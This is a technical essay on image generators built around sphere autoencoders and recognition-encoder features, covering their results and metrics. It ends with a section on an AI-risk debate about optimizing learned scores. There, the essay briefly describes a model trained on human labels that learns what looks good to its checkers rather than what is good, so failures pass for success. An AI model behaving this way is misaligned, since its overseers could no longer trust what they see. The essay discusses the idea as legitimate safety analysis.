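- It decodes a lightly noised code and compares the result with the original, both in pixels and in the features of a recognition network.
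- It decodes the same code with more noise and compares the result with the first reconstruction.
- It encodes the second reconstruction and compares its code with the original one.

To generate a picture, the model decodes a random point on the sphere. It can then improve the picture by encoding it, adding noise and decoding it again. On CIFAR-10 with class labels, the FID was 18.68 after one pass, 2.72 after four and 1.65 after six. The largest ImageNet model reached 4.02 with four passes. Yue and colleagues noted that edges were still slightly blurred. Training for twice as long on CIFAR-10 lowered the FID to 0.94, but some samples were then nearly identical to the mirror image of a training picture of a bird.

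### The missing five degrees

The angle between a random point and any given code is close to 90°. Its cosine averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√L, where L is the number of dimensions. In the successor model's 98,304 dimensions, the angle is 90° give or take about 0.2°, and the spread is nearly the same in 65,536 dimensions. The main range of training angles stopped at 85°, 22 standard deviations from 90°. One training draw in ten used angles between 85° and 89°, but even 89° is more than four standard deviations away.

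The missing degrees matter because a code at 85° still contains a good deal of information about its picture. The noise is 11.4 times as long as the code, but the information that survives can be as much as

(L/2) log₂(1 + 1/σ²) ≈ 360 bits

It takes only about 20 bits to identify one of ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs, so the decoder can learn to rely on traces of a real picture that a random point doesn't have.

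A wider range of angles helped only up to a point. In a smaller ImageNet model, the one-pass FID was 60.1 with a maximum angle of 80°, 15.4 with 85° and 23.3 with 88°. The formula can't reach 90° because tan α becomes infinite.

### Dividing the decoder's work

Yue and colleagues replaced the formula in Sphere Encoder 2, which followed in October 2026:

z(α) = cos(α) z + sin(α) f(e)

At 0° this is the original code, and at 90° it is a random point. Its length stays almost constant in between because z and f(e) are nearly perpendicular. Training draws α uniformly from 0° to 90°, and the decoder receives α and the class label along with the code.

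Reaching 90° worsens the blur that a pixel loss causes. A code at that angle contains no information about the original picture, so the decoder would minimize the pixel loss by returning the average picture of the class. Sphere Encoder 2 therefore uses the pixel loss mainly below 70° and adds mainly a semantic loss and a score-matching loss above it, with a gradual change between about 65° and 75°. A weaker term also compares the codes of the generated and original pictures.

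The semantic loss compares a classifier's logits for the two pictures. It keeps the subject similar but lets layout and appearance vary. With this loss alone, the pictures had a waffle-like texture, which the score-matching loss is meant to remove.

That loss works on features from ConvNeXt V2, a frozen recognition network. Alongside the decoder, training fits two small denoisers, one to the features of real pictures and the other to those of generated ones. A denoiser's correction is proportional to the score function, so the difference between the two outputs is

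r_real(u) − r_fake(u) = σ² ∇ log [ p_real(u) / p_fake(u) ]

where u is a noisy feature vector, σ² is the noise variance and the densities include the noise. Training changes the decoder so that the features of its pictures move in this direction, towards features that are more common in real pictures than in generated ones.

Subtracting the second score, that of the generated pictures, keeps them varied. Suppose a feature u follows N(0, 1) in real pictures, but its standard deviation in generated ones is only 0.5, with the same mean. If we ignore the added noise, the real score is −u and the generated score is −4u. The difference is 3u, which pushes the generated values away from 0. Following the real score alone would pull them all towards 0, the mode. When the two distributions match, the difference is zero and the generated values are no longer pushed.

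### Which changes mattered

Yue and colleagues added the parts one at a time on Oxford Flowers, a set of 8,189 photographs of 102 kinds of flower. The table gives results for one pass. FDr⁶ is Yang and colleagues' Fréchet distance averaged over six recognition networks.

| Training | FDr⁶ | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder, pixel loss at all angles | 51.93 | 332.27 |
| Decoder also receives the angle | 35.65 | 219.34 |
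| Semantic loss replaces the pixel loss above 70° | 5.39 | 15.26 |
| Score-matching loss added | 2.63 | 10.01 |
| Comparison of codes added | 2.33 | 9.32 |

Removing the pixel loss at large angles brought by far the largest improvement. However, the model in the first row is much worse than the original Sphere Encoder, which had an FDr⁶ of 10.59 with one pass on the same flowers. Some of the improvement therefore makes up for its weaker starting point, which lacks the original's trained encoder and consistency losses.

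The maximum angle also mattered. Raising it from 80° to 88° lowered the best one-pass FDr⁶ from 7.79 to 2.47, but a further increase to 90° lowered it only to 2.32.

Sampling also uses the decoder slightly differently from training. Given a random point and the correct angle of 90°, the decoder produces almost identical pictures within a class. Yue and colleagues instead give it an angle of about 84° or 85.5°, depending on the model, even though the point is still random. The decoder then treats the noise as if it contained traces of a picture, and the results vary. For a smaller ImageNet model, the FID was 20.6 with the correct angle and 3.2 with an angle of 86°. Training at 90° improves the decoder, but the best results still depend on some mismatch between training and sampling.

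### Results and cost on ImageNet

The next table compares models at 256 by 256 pixels. PixelDiT is a diffusion model that works directly on pixels. "Guided" means that the sampler also runs the network without the class label and exaggerates the difference between the two outputs, which doubles the number of decoder or denoiser runs. The table gives computation in billions of arithmetic operations per picture.

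| Model | Passes or steps | Computation | FDr⁶ | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere Encoder, largest | 4, guided | 13,326 | 10.44 | 4.02 |
| Sphere Encoder 2, large | 1 | 115 | 11.96 | 8.59 |
| Sphere Encoder 2, large | 4 | 460 | 5.77 | 4.19 |
| Same, with a Fréchet loss | 1 | 115 | 13.97 | 5.14 |
| Same, with a Fréchet loss | 4 | 460 | 5.14 | 2.44 |
| PixelDiT-XL | 100, guided | 30,200 | 4.46 | 1.66 |

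With four passes, Sphere Encoder 2 comes fairly close to PixelDiT on FDr⁶ with about one sixty-sixth of the computation. At 512 by 512 pixels, the guided four-pass version produced 62.8 pictures per second on one graphics processor, compared with 4.5 for JiT-L, another pixel diffusion model. A single pass is still clearly worse than four, and by both measures also worse than four guided passes of the original model. The smaller version's FDr⁶ improved from 14.50 after one pass to 8.62 after four, then slowly worsened to 10.05 after 500.

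The Fréchet loss trains the decoder directly to reduce distances like the FID, computed with Inception and two other networks. It lowered the four-pass FID from 4.19 to 2.44, but Yue and colleagues saw no difference between pictures from the smaller model trained with and without it. With one pass of the large model, the loss improved the FID but worsened FDr⁶. FDr⁶ isn't fully independent of the training either, since one of its six networks is a larger version of the ConvNeXt V2 used in the loss.

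Sphere Encoder 2's reconstructions are softer than its generated pictures, because only the generated ones are trained with the score-matching loss. A good generator doesn't have to reconstruct sharply, but it does need some reconstruction training. When the pixel loss stopped at 10° instead of 70°, the one-pass FDr⁶ on flowers rose to 37.1.

### How plain is this autoencoder?

Sphere Encoder 2 needs only an encoder and a decoder to generate images, with no other model to choose the codes. A single pass needs only the decoder. Training relies on more models. The encoder is a frozen DINOv3, and the losses also use other recognition networks. Two denoisers, which are small diffusion-type models, estimate the distribution of features during training but aren't needed afterward.

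The choice of borrowed network affects the results. In early tests on flowers, replacing DINOv3 with SigLIP2, an encoder trained on pictures and captions, raised the one-pass FDr⁶ from 3.92 to 5.82. Using a version of ConvNeXt V2 without its final training on ImageNet labels raised it to 4.92. Yue and colleagues don't report results for the full method with an encoder trained from scratch, so it is unclear how much of the quality depends on DINOv3.

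Class labels help too. Without them, the original Sphere Encoder's one-pass FID on CIFAR-10 was 35.67 instead of 18.68, even with twice as many training epochs. After six passes, the gap narrowed to 2.34 against 1.65. The labels can also be captions. A version of Sphere Encoder 2 that received captions generated pink sunflowers, although all the sunflowers in its training set were yellow.

### Separating generation from reconstruction again

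Do, Nguyen and Li (2026), in *Efficient Image Synthesis with Sphere Latent Encoder*, kept the sphere but gave up the single autoencoder. They argue that reconstruction works best with little noise and generation with a lot, so using one network for both requires a compromise. Converting between codes and pictures on every pass also wastes computation.

Their system, published in May 2026, uses a frozen representation autoencoder, which pairs the recognition encoder DINOv2 with a decoder trained to invert its codes. A separate network learns to denoise codes on the sphere. Sampling repeats the denoising and decodes once, at the end. With four guided steps on ImageNet, the system reached an FID of 2.25 and an FDr⁶ of 4.36, slightly better than Sphere Encoder 2. It needed 2,051 billion operations, less than a sixth of the original Sphere Encoder's computation but more than four times that of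 Sphere Encoder 2 with four unguided passes. Do and colleagues acknowledge that producing good pictures in a single step remains difficult.

Starting from a pretrained recognition network isn't enough by itself. When Do and colleagues started both methods from DINOv2 and trained them for 150 epochs, the original Sphere Encoder reached an FID of 18.50, while their method reached 2.60. Rescaling onto the sphere also mattered, since leaving it out raised the FID from 4.68 to 89.68 on 100 ImageNet classes.

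The choice of autoencoder had an even larger effect. On photographs of animal faces, the FID was 10.63 with the representation autoencoder and 172.25 with the VAE from FLUX, a text-to-image generator. But the representation autoencoder uses 768 numbers for each position in the picture and the VAE uses only 16, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from recognition training and how much from the larger code.

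## Why do image generators now work inside recognition encoders?

The kind of autoencoder that Do and colleagues used comes from *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025). It was designed to replace diffusion models' VAE, which had hardly changed since 2021.

### Latent diffusion

Latent diffusion dates from 2021 and became widely known through Stable Diffusion. A VAE is trained first and then frozen, and a diffusion model learns the distribution of the VAE's codes. To generate an image, the diffusion model produces a code and the VAE's decoder converts it to pixels. Holes in the VAE's prior matter much less here, because the codes come from the diffusion model instead.

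Stable Diffusion's VAE turns a 256 by 256 colour picture, which has 196,608 pixel values, into a grid of 32 by 32 positions with 4 numbers each. The diffusion model therefore handles only 4,096 numbers, one forty-eighth as many.

Razavi, Leng and Zheng (2026), in *Representation Conditioning for Generation*, set out a common way to train such a model. It mixes a code z₀ with normal noise ε,

zₜ = (1 − t) z₀ + t ε

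and trains a network to predict the velocity v = ε − z₀ from zₜ and t. Since z₀ = zₜ − tv, an estimate of the velocity is also an estimate of the clean code, so this is another form of learning to remove noise. The network is usually a transformer, which treats the code as a sequence of tokens, one for each patch, and updates them in a series of blocks.

The VAE learns to reproduce pixels, and its codes don't make the subject of a picture easy to identify. Zheng and colleagues report the ImageNet accuracy of linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on frozen features. Accuracy is about 8% with the VAE's codes and 84.5% with DINOv2's features.

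### Aligning a diffusion model with an encoder

Representation alignment (REPA), a method from 2024, trains part of the diffusion model to compute recognition features. For each patch n of a training picture, let yₙ be the features that a frozen DINOv2 computes from the clean picture. Let hₙ be the diffusion model's own features after its eighth block, computed from the noisy code. A small extra network g translates between the two, and training adds the loss

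L = −average over n of cos(yₙ, g(hₙ))

The first eight blocks therefore learn to predict DINOv2's output for the clean picture from a noisy code. g and DINOv2 aren't needed after training, so sampling takes no more compute than before.

SiT, a diffusion transformer that uses the VAE's codes, reached an FID of 8.61 without guidance after 1,400 epochs. With REPA it reached 7.90 after 80 epochs and 5.78 after 800. Both versions use the same codes and basic network, so this is good evidence that the recognition features help. But DINOv2 learned from 142 million pictures, more than a hundred times as many as ImageNet has, so some of the benefit may come from the extra data.

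### Generating an encoder's features

Zheng and colleagues trained the diffusion model to generate recognition features directly. Their representation autoencoder (RAE) uses a frozen encoder, either DINOv2, SigLIP2 or a masked autoencoder (MAE). They train only the decoder, with a loss that combines pixel error, a comparison of network features and a GAN loss. The standard version uses DINOv2, which turns each of 256 patches into a token of 768 numbers. The total is 196,608 numbers, as many as the picture has pixel values, so this autoencoder doesn't compress the picture.

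Recognition encoders keep enough detail to reconstruct images well, though many researchers had assumed otherwise. The reconstructions had an FID of 0.49 with DINOv2, 0.53 with SigLIP2 and 0.16 with MAE, all better than the 0.62 for Stable Diffusion's VAE. Reconstruction quality didn't predict generation quality, since DINOv2 gave the best generated pictures even though MAE reconstructed best.

Reconstructions with a low FID can also be unfaithful to the original images, because a decoder trained with a GAN loss can fill in plausible detail that differs from the original. Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 18.93 decibels for a standard RAE in *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, which corresponds to a typical error of about 29 of the 255 brightness steps.

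### What larger codes require

Generation with RAE codes worked badly at first. The table shows how Zheng and colleagues improved it. The FIDs were measured after 80 epochs, without guidance.

| Training | FID |
|---|---|
| Large diffusion transformer, VAE codes | 7.13 |
| Same transformer, DINOv2 codes | 23.08 |
| Noise schedule adjusted to the size of the code | 4.81 |
| Decoder also trained on noisy codes | 4.28 |
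| Wide final layers added to the transformer | 2.16 |

A small transformer did far worse, with an FID of 215.76, because it was too narrow. A transformer's width is the number of values it carries for each token from one block to the next. Zheng and colleagues trained small networks on a single picture, which an adequate network should be able to memorise. A network of width 384 failed even with twice as many layers, but widening it to 768, the number of values in each token, was enough.

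The velocity contains the noise, and noise varies in every direction even if real codes vary in only a few. A network that passes n numbers through a width of d < n has to lose some of these directions. For a single picture, Zheng and colleagues proved that the average loss per number is at least

(n − d) / n

The measured losses came close to this limit. With d = 384 and n = 768, the limit is 0.5 and the loss was 0.52. With n = 1,024, the limit is 0.625 for d = 384 and 0.25 for d = 768, and the losses were 0.65 and 0.27. The argument depends on the network predicting the velocity. If it predicted only the clean code, its target for a single picture would be constant, and the limit would disappear.

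Widening every block takes a lot of computation, because the amount grows with the square of the width. The final design therefore adds just two layers of width 2,048, which receive the noisy code directly. With the VAE's small codes, the same addition worsened the FID from 7.13 to 11.70.

The noise schedule has to change because larger codes are more redundant. If 48 numbers all record the same brightness, averaging them reduces the noise by a factor of √48, or about 6.9, so an amount of noise that would hide a single number leaves the brightness readable. Zheng and colleagues replaced each noise level t by

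t′ = αt / (1 + (α − 1)t), with α = √(196,608 / 4,096) ≈ 6.9

This multiplies the noise-to-signal ratio, t / (1 − t), by α. For example, a noise level of 0.5 becomes 0.87, so training spends more time on codes that are mostly noise.

The decoder needs to be trained on imperfect codes because a diffusion model never generates exactly the codes that the encoder would compute. Adding random amounts of noise to the codes during decoder training improved the generated pictures but worsened the reconstruction FID from 0.49 to 0.57, because the decoder then discards some fine detail.

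After 800 epochs, the RAE model reached an FID of 1.51 without guidance and 1.13 with it. Its guidance method, AutoGuidance, exaggerates the difference between the model's prediction and that of a weaker model. The FID was also 1.13 at 512 by 512 pixels. Zheng and colleagues generated the same number of pictures for each class, which lowers the FID by about 0.1 compared with choosing classes at random. They re-evaluated several earlier models in the same way.

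### Does the encoder deserve the credit?

Raw pixels provide a partial control, because a patch of 16 by 16 colour pixels also has 768 numbers. Zheng and colleagues trained the same transformers on such patches for 80 epochs. The FID was 51.09 without the wide layers and 30.56 with them, compared with 4.28 and 2.16 for DINOv2 codes. Large codes alone are therefore not enough. But the pixel models had no decoder trained to produce realistic pictures, so the comparison doesn't separate the encoder's contribution from the decoder's.

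In another test, a new decoder turned the 256 tokens into pictures of 512 by 512 pixels, with no change to the diffusion model. The FID was 1.61, not far from the 1.13 of a model that generated four times as many tokens. The decoder can evidently add much plausible detail, although FID measures only part of it because pictures are first shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels.

Changing only the encoder and its decoder is a better test of the encoder's effect. Singh and colleagues did this with the original RAE method, training diffusion models on the codes of many encoders for 20 epochs. The FID ranged from 3.30 for DINOv3-L to 13.84 for MoCo v3, an older encoder.

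### RAEv2

In May 2026, Singh and colleagues published RAEv2, which trains much faster. Its code is the sum of the features from the encoder's last K layers instead of the last layer alone:

x = z_{L−K+1} + … + z_L

Earlier layers retain more texture and spatial detail, and summing their outputs doesn't make the code larger. Summing 23 of DINOv3-L's 24 layers raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio to 27.03 decibels, a typical error of about 11 brightness steps. Linear probe accuracy fell only slightly, from 85.39% to 85.24%.

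Summing fewer layers improved generation. After 80 epochs, the best FID was 1.50 without guidance, at K near 1, and 1.06 with guidance, at K = 7. Summing 23 layers gave an FID of 3.01 without guidance and 1.25 with it.

RAEv2 also uses REPA, with the same encoder providing both the codes and the targets. This improved generation for every encoder tested, although it seems redundant because the diffusion model already receives noisy versions of those features. REPA improved the spatial structure of the diffusion model's inner features, meaning how the features of different patches relate to each other, but hardly changed how well a linear probe could recognise objects from them.

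The combination has another benefit. In an RAE, the clean code consists of the encoder's features, so REPA's small network g predicts the clean code from the early blocks alone. This is a weaker version of the full model's prediction, which is just what AutoGuidance needs:

x̂_guided = x̂_full + w (x̂_full − x̂_early)

Both predictions come from the same run of the network, so guidance requires neither a second model nor a second run.

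| Guidance for RAEv2 (K = 7) | FID |
|---|---|
| None | 1.65 |
| Comparison with the model run without a class label | 1.49 |
| AutoGuidance with a separate weaker model | 1.14 |
| Comparison with the prediction from the early blocks | 1.06 |

RAEv2 needed 35 epochs to reach an unguided FID of 2, compared with 177 for the original RAE. Its full 80 epochs took about 12 hours on 32 H100 graphics processors, whereas the original's 800 took over a week. RAEv2's stronger encoder explains only part of the gain. At 20 epochs, replacing DINOv2-B with DINOv3-L in the original method lowered the FID from 3.75 to 3.30, and switching to RAEv2 with K = 1 lowered it further to 2.61. The epoch counts and training times don't include training the encoder.

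Singh and colleagues also trained models to generate pictures from captions. On GenEval, which tests whether the requested objects appear as described, the models scored 41.7 with the VAE from FLUX, 58.4 with the original RAE and 62.4 with RAEv2. Fine-tuning on a small curated set raised the scores to 78.3, 81.5 and 82.7, which narrowed the differences.

### Which encoders work best?

Singh and colleagues compared 27 encoders to find out what makes one useful. For each encoder, they measured linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet and a spatial score, which is higher when nearby patches have more similar features than distant ones. They correlated both measures with the generator's FID after 20 epochs of training.

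When the encoder defined the codes, as in an RAE, probe accuracy predicted the FID well (|r| = 0.81) and spatial structure barely did (|r| = 0.13). When the encoder served only as a REPA target for a model using VAE codes, spatial structure predicted the FID well (|r| = 0.89), and encoders with higher probe accuracy tended to do slightly worse. With both methods together, neither measure alone predicted the FID strongly, but their average did (|r| = 0.83).

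The RAE result may arise because the generator receives a class label. If the codes of each class lie close together and apart from those of other classes, the label greatly narrows the range of likely codes. The measurements may also favour this result, because the probe tests ImageNet labels and FID uses features from a network trained on the same labels.

Although the correlation with spatial structure is weak, such structure may still help RAEs when the encoders' probe accuracies are about equal. Five of the encoders that Singh and colleagues list have accuracies between 83.9% and 85.5%. The two with high spatial scores, DINOv2-B and DINOv3-B, gave FIDs of 3.75 and 4.25, while the three with low scores gave 7.06 to 8.60. However, both of the better encoders belong to the DINO family, which could have other advantages. Many of the 27 encoders are related in this way, so they provide less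 evidence than 27 independent ones would.

### Lost detail

Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *RPiAE* that a frozen encoder limits how faithfully the decoder can reproduce a picture. This matters most for editing, because details that a generator could invent in a new picture, such as a person's face or the background, should stay the same while something else changes.

Their remedy is to continue training the encoder for reconstruction while keeping its features f close to those of a frozen copy, f_copy, with the penalty

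‖f − f_copy‖²

A small VAE then compresses the features into shorter codes for the diffusion model. Loosening the penalty improved reconstruction but worsened generation, which shows why the encoder needs a restraint. A looser form, which compared features only after normalising them, gave a reconstruction FID of 0.16 and a generation FID of 9.85, compared with 0.53 and 3.93 for the penalty above. Gong and colleagues report that the complete method outperforms other autoencoders at editing pictures and generating them from captions.

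RAEv2 offers a partial answer, because its sharper reconstructions show that a frozen encoder's earlier layers still contain much of the missing detail. But the conflict remains, since using nearly all the layers made generation worse. The detail also mattered in a test where models predicted video of what a moving robot would see next. The original RAE's frames flickered, and the number of windows on a building could change from one frame to the next. On a standard video measure, the original RAE's error was 312, compared with 201 for an earlier model named NWM and 106 for RAEv2.

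Other researchers add a separate path for detail. According to *DC-SAE* (2026), an earlier design called SVG supplements frozen DINO features with a small extra encoder. DC-SAE does something similar for codes with far fewer tokens, where reconstruction from recognition features alone is poor.

### Encoders as guides

A generator can also use recognition features without generating them. *PixelDiT2* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) runs diffusion directly on pixels, so it needs no decoder. At every denoising step, a frozen DINOv3 processes the current noisy picture, and a small network turns its features into instructions for each patch. DINOv3 learned from clean pictures, so its features change considerably when the input is noisy. The small network receives the noise level and learns to compensate for this change.

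Yu and colleagues tested this guidance and REPA separately and together, using the same small DINOv3 encoder for both. After 480 epochs, the FID was 2.19 without recognition features, 1.83 with the guidance, 1.73 with REPA and 1.59 with both. A decoder cannot explain these differences, so they are more direct evidence than the RAE results that recognition features help. They also show that a pixel model can do fairly well without such features if it has guidance and enough training, which the 80-epoch pixel test by Zheng and colleagues could not show.

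Razavi and colleagues kept the VAE's codes and also used REPA's small network g, which is normally discarded. During training, the later blocks receive a summary of the encoder's features for the clean picture. No clean picture exists during sampling, so the model uses g's prediction of those features instead. Because this prediction is poor when the code is very noisy, training supplies the summary only at noise levels below 0.5. After 80 epochs, the FID without guidance was 3.25, compared with 7.90 for REPA alone. With guidance and longer training, most of this advantage disappeared.

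The next table compares the main designs on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. REPA-E is a version of REPA that also adjusts the VAE during training. Differences of about 0.1 may come from how each group chose its classes for sampling.

| Model | What it generates | Use of the recognition encoder | Epochs | FID without guidance | FID with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiT | VAE codes | None | 1,400 | 8.61 | 2.06 |
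| SiT with REPA | VAE codes | Training target | 800 | 5.78 | 1.29 |
| REPA-E | Adjusted VAE codes | Training target | 800 | 1.70 | 1.15 |
| RAE | DINOv2 features | Provides the codes | 800 | 1.51 | 1.13 |
| RAEv2 (K = 7) | Sum of DINOv3 layers | Provides the codes and the target | 80 | 1.65 | 1.06 |
| PixelDiT2 | Pixels | Guide during sampling, training target | 600 | not given | 1.46 |

REPA-E comes close to RAE's final quality while still using a VAE, so the main advantage of working inside a recognition encoder is faster training.

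### Do the scores favour similar features?

FID can no longer reliably distinguish between the best of these models. *The Fault in Our Metrics* reports an FID of 0.85 for 50,000 real photographs drawn from ImageNet's training set and compared with the full set, so RAEv2's 1.06 leaves little room for improvement. Poor pictures can also get good FIDs. Yang and colleagues optimised a generator for Inception-based measures, and it reached an FID of 2.09 and an Inception Score of 660, but its pictures had unnatural colours and obvious flaws.

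To compute their broader measure, FDrᵏ, one takes each of k recognition networks φ and divides the distance between generated pictures G and training photographs T by the distance between validation photographs V and T:

FDr_φ = FD_φ(G, T) / FD_φ(V, T)

FDrᵏ is the arithmetic mean of these ratios. The usual version, FDr⁶, uses Inception, ConvNeXt V2, DINOv2, MAE, SigLIP2 and CLIP.

An RAE learns the distribution of DINOv2 features, and the DINOv2 part of FDr⁶ measures how well a generator matches that distribution, using a larger DINOv2 model. If encoding the decoded pictures returned the codes that the diffusion model had generated, a perfect diffusion model would get a perfect score from the same encoder, even if the pictures had flaws that the encoder doesn't detect. Yang and colleagues showed how large such an effect can be by training a generator directly on the DINOv2 distance. The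 generator's ratio for DINOv2 fell from 10.13 to 2.11, but its ratio for CLIP, which wasn't used in training, fell only from 23.30 to 15.83, and its ratio for Inception got worse.

The ratios for four generators allow a rough check for this bias.

| Network | SiT with REPA | REPA-E | RAE | RAEv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| ConvNeXt | 1.22 | 1.28 | 1.79 | 0.77 |
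| DINOv2 | 4.27 | 2.44 | 2.11 | 1.15 |
| MAE | 3.85 | 2.52 | 3.30 | 2.67 |
| SigLIP | 9.87 | 5.04 | 3.79 | 2.54 |
| CLIP | 12.65 | 6.28 | 7.87 | 5.21 |
| Average (FDr⁶) | 5.45 | 3.04 | 3.26 | 2.17 |

RAE beats REPA-E clearly on DINOv2 and SigLIP but loses on ConvNeXt, MAE and CLIP. Without DINOv2, the averages are 3.16 for REPA-E, 3.49 for RAE and 2.37 for RAEv2. The order stays the same, and RAEv2's lead over REPA-E shrinks from 29% to 25%. Any bias towards DINO-based generators therefore seems too small to explain RAEv2's lead. DINOv2 also has limited influence on the average, since it contributes 11% of RAE's total while CLIP contributes 40%. The check isn't complete, because the other networks may miss some of the same flaws as DINOv2.

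Researchers disagree about which network to use for judging generators. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) prefers a DINOv2-based distance to FID because it agrees better with human judgement. That is a reasonable argument for using it to compare generators in general, but a generator built on DINOv2 still has an advantage. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) tests one such generator and treats a CLIP-based measure as the more independent check. *Generate in Reconstruction Space, Match in Semantic Space* (2026) likewise judges its generators with CLIP and DINOv2. One of them had learned to match features derived from Inception, and its FID was misleading, because generators that matched other recognition features did better on almost every measure based on CLIP and DINOv2.

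A simple precaution is to keep some networks out of training and use them only for evaluation. *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) trains with SigLIP2, Inception and MAE, and reports a separate average, FDr³, over the other three networks. For an RAE built on DINOv2, this would mean leaving DINOv2 out of the evaluation and giving more weight to human comparisons. In the study by Yang and colleagues, 17 people cast 2,929 votes, and even the most popular generator lost to real photographs.

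## What does the "most face-like image" show about learned goals?

The difference between drawing samples and searching for the highest score also matters in a dispute about AI risk. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) lists gaps in the usual argument that AI systems more capable than people would cause a catastrophe. Part of that argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who argued that human value is fragile. For example, a powerful system that valued good experiences but had nothing like boredom might fill the future with copies of a single experience.

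Grace compared human values with faces, which could also be called fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. Networks trained on photographs still produce faces with noses and nostrils, although nobody listed these features for them. Perhaps networks could learn human values just as completely.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, replied that the relevant picture is the one a model rates most face-like, and that it doesn't look human. A system pursuing a goal searches for high-scoring outcomes, so typical samples are weak evidence of what it would choose.

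### Nobody makes faces that way

One answer to Soares is that face generators don't maximise anything when they produce a picture. Grace's examples came from a GAN, whose generator turns random codes into faces. The GAN needs its discriminator, the network that judges whether pictures are real, only in training. Diffusion models also draw samples, and using more computation to sample makes the results more accurate, not more extreme.

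A discriminator's score isn't really a measure of how face-like a picture is, either. For a fixed generator, and equal numbers of real and generated pictures, the best possible discriminator gives the probability that a picture is real:

D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_generated(x))

Suppose real data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while the generator's outputs have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5. At 0, the most common real value, D is only 1/3. At 3, where real data are rare, D is above 0.9999, and it keeps rising further out. D is highest for whatever is least like the current fakes. If the generator becomes perfect, D is ½ everywhere there are data, so no picture is the most face-like.

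This makes the discriminator a poor choice for Soares's test, but it doesn't remove his concern. If one instead searches a classifier trained to recognise faces for the most face-like image, the result is often an adversarial pattern.

### The face at code zero

Another critic suggested that "most face-like" could instead mean the point of highest density in the generator's code space. If the code consists of standard normal numbers, this is the point where they are all zero. In StyleGAN2-ADA, a GAN, that point produced an ordinary human face. The critic expected diffusion models to behave the same way.

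However, the densest code need not give the densest picture, because a generator stretches some parts of the code space and compresses others. For a single number and an increasing function x = G(z), the densities are related by

p(x) = p(z) / G′(z)

Let z follow N(0, 1) and let x = G(z) = eᶻ. The density of the code z is highest at z = 0, which gives x = 1, where the density of x is 0.40. But the density of x is highest at x = e⁻¹, or about 0.37, where it is 0.66. The code for that point is z = −1. For a GAN with a code of 512 numbers, the outputs have no ordinary density over pixels to compare, because they lie on a thin surface within the space of all pictures.

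The zero code is also unusual. Random codes of 512 numbers have a length of about 23, so training rarely or never includes anything near zero. StyleGAN2-ADA still produces a face from the zero code, which is mild evidence that it handles unusual codes well. We can't assume the same of diffusion models, which can do badly with unusual starting noise. In the earlier example of a normal distribution centred on a grey image, an exact sampler that adds no fresh noise would turn zero noise into that grey image.

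More importantly, setting the code to zero shows what the generator does at one special input. It doesn't maximise a learned score, whereas Soares was asking what happens when a search looks for the input that scores highest.

### Why people avoid the search

Ege Erdil discussed Grace's essay in a recorded conversation with Ronny Fernandez, who found it more convincing than Erdil did. In a later exchange, Erdil accepted that nobody generates faces by fixing a discriminator and maximising its score. He argued that people avoid this method because they know it fails, and that the same failure is the danger when a strong optimiser maximises a learned score. A score can be accurate on its training data and still be badly wrong about the unusual inputs that a search finds.

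Erdil also argued that a model sampling the actions people would take may work faster than people, but it won't find good plans that people would never have thought of. To do better, one has to prefer plans with higher scores, which brings back the search.

His opponent answered that a planner could work like a guided diffusion model. One network would keep the plans realistic while another steered them towards good outcomes, and developers could keep retraining the steering network as the other improved. He accepted that steering too strongly produces bizarre pictures, but blamed a badly chosen setting rather than the method.

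Another participant replied that the drawback of this kind of realism is that it stays close to what is already common. He predicted that a diffusion model would be very hard to steer towards faces if its training pictures contained none. The plug-and-play method's failure with giraffes suggests the same. If good plans for an advanced AI are unlike anything in its training data, a prior over familiar plans would either exclude them or give little protection.

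So Soares's picture is a poor description of how image generators work, but a reasonable warning about using a learned score as a goal. How much it matters for future AI systems depends on how hard they search and what restrains them, and we can't determine that from face generators.

### Judging faces and judging outcomes

Fernandez raised a different problem with Grace's comparison. People can tell almost perfectly whether a picture shows a face, but they are much worse at telling whether a plan will have good results. If a system has to keep a diamond safe in a room, for example, some failures would look exactly like success to the people checking. If those people provide the training labels, a network could learn what looks good to them instead of what is good, without making any visible mistakes in training.

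Erdil added that errors in pictures do little harm. If one face in a million is distorted, developers can look at it and correct the model, but they may not get that chance if a single wrong decision does irreversible damage. Fernandez said he would still feel much safer with a system that failed once in a million times than with one that always aimed at a worthless future. That is a fair point, but the risk also depends on how many decisions the system makes. If each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a million decisions is about 63%.

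Others in the debate thought the comparison missed the main worry. They had always expected a very capable AI to understand human values, but doubted that it would act on them. Grace's argument addresses this doubt only if developers can use the learned concept as the system's goal early enough in training.

### Ironing out the errors

Zack M. Davis's *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) connects the dispute with adversarial examples. Davis agrees that networks are unlikely to leave out one essential feature, but argues that a function can be right on nearly all natural inputs and still be unsafe as the target of an enormous search. He cites an experiment with points on two concentric high-dimensional spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3. A network trained on a million points made no errors in 10 million random tests, yet its boundary between the classes was wrong along most axes. The network therefore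 misclassified some points on the spheres themselves, which random testing hadn't found.

Researchers already disagreed in 2018 about whether training can remove such errors. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever it learned, and thought a powerful intelligence could always find them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought adversarial training would probably work for images if the network and the dataset were large enough.

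Davis sees some support for Christiano in an experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo. They trained robust image classifiers and then altered photographs to change the classifiers' answers. They moved each picture by a distance of up to 30, while two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. The alterations also changed what people saw when they viewed the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds, but random changes of the same size had no effect. To fool these classifiers, the search had to find changes that are meaningful to people.

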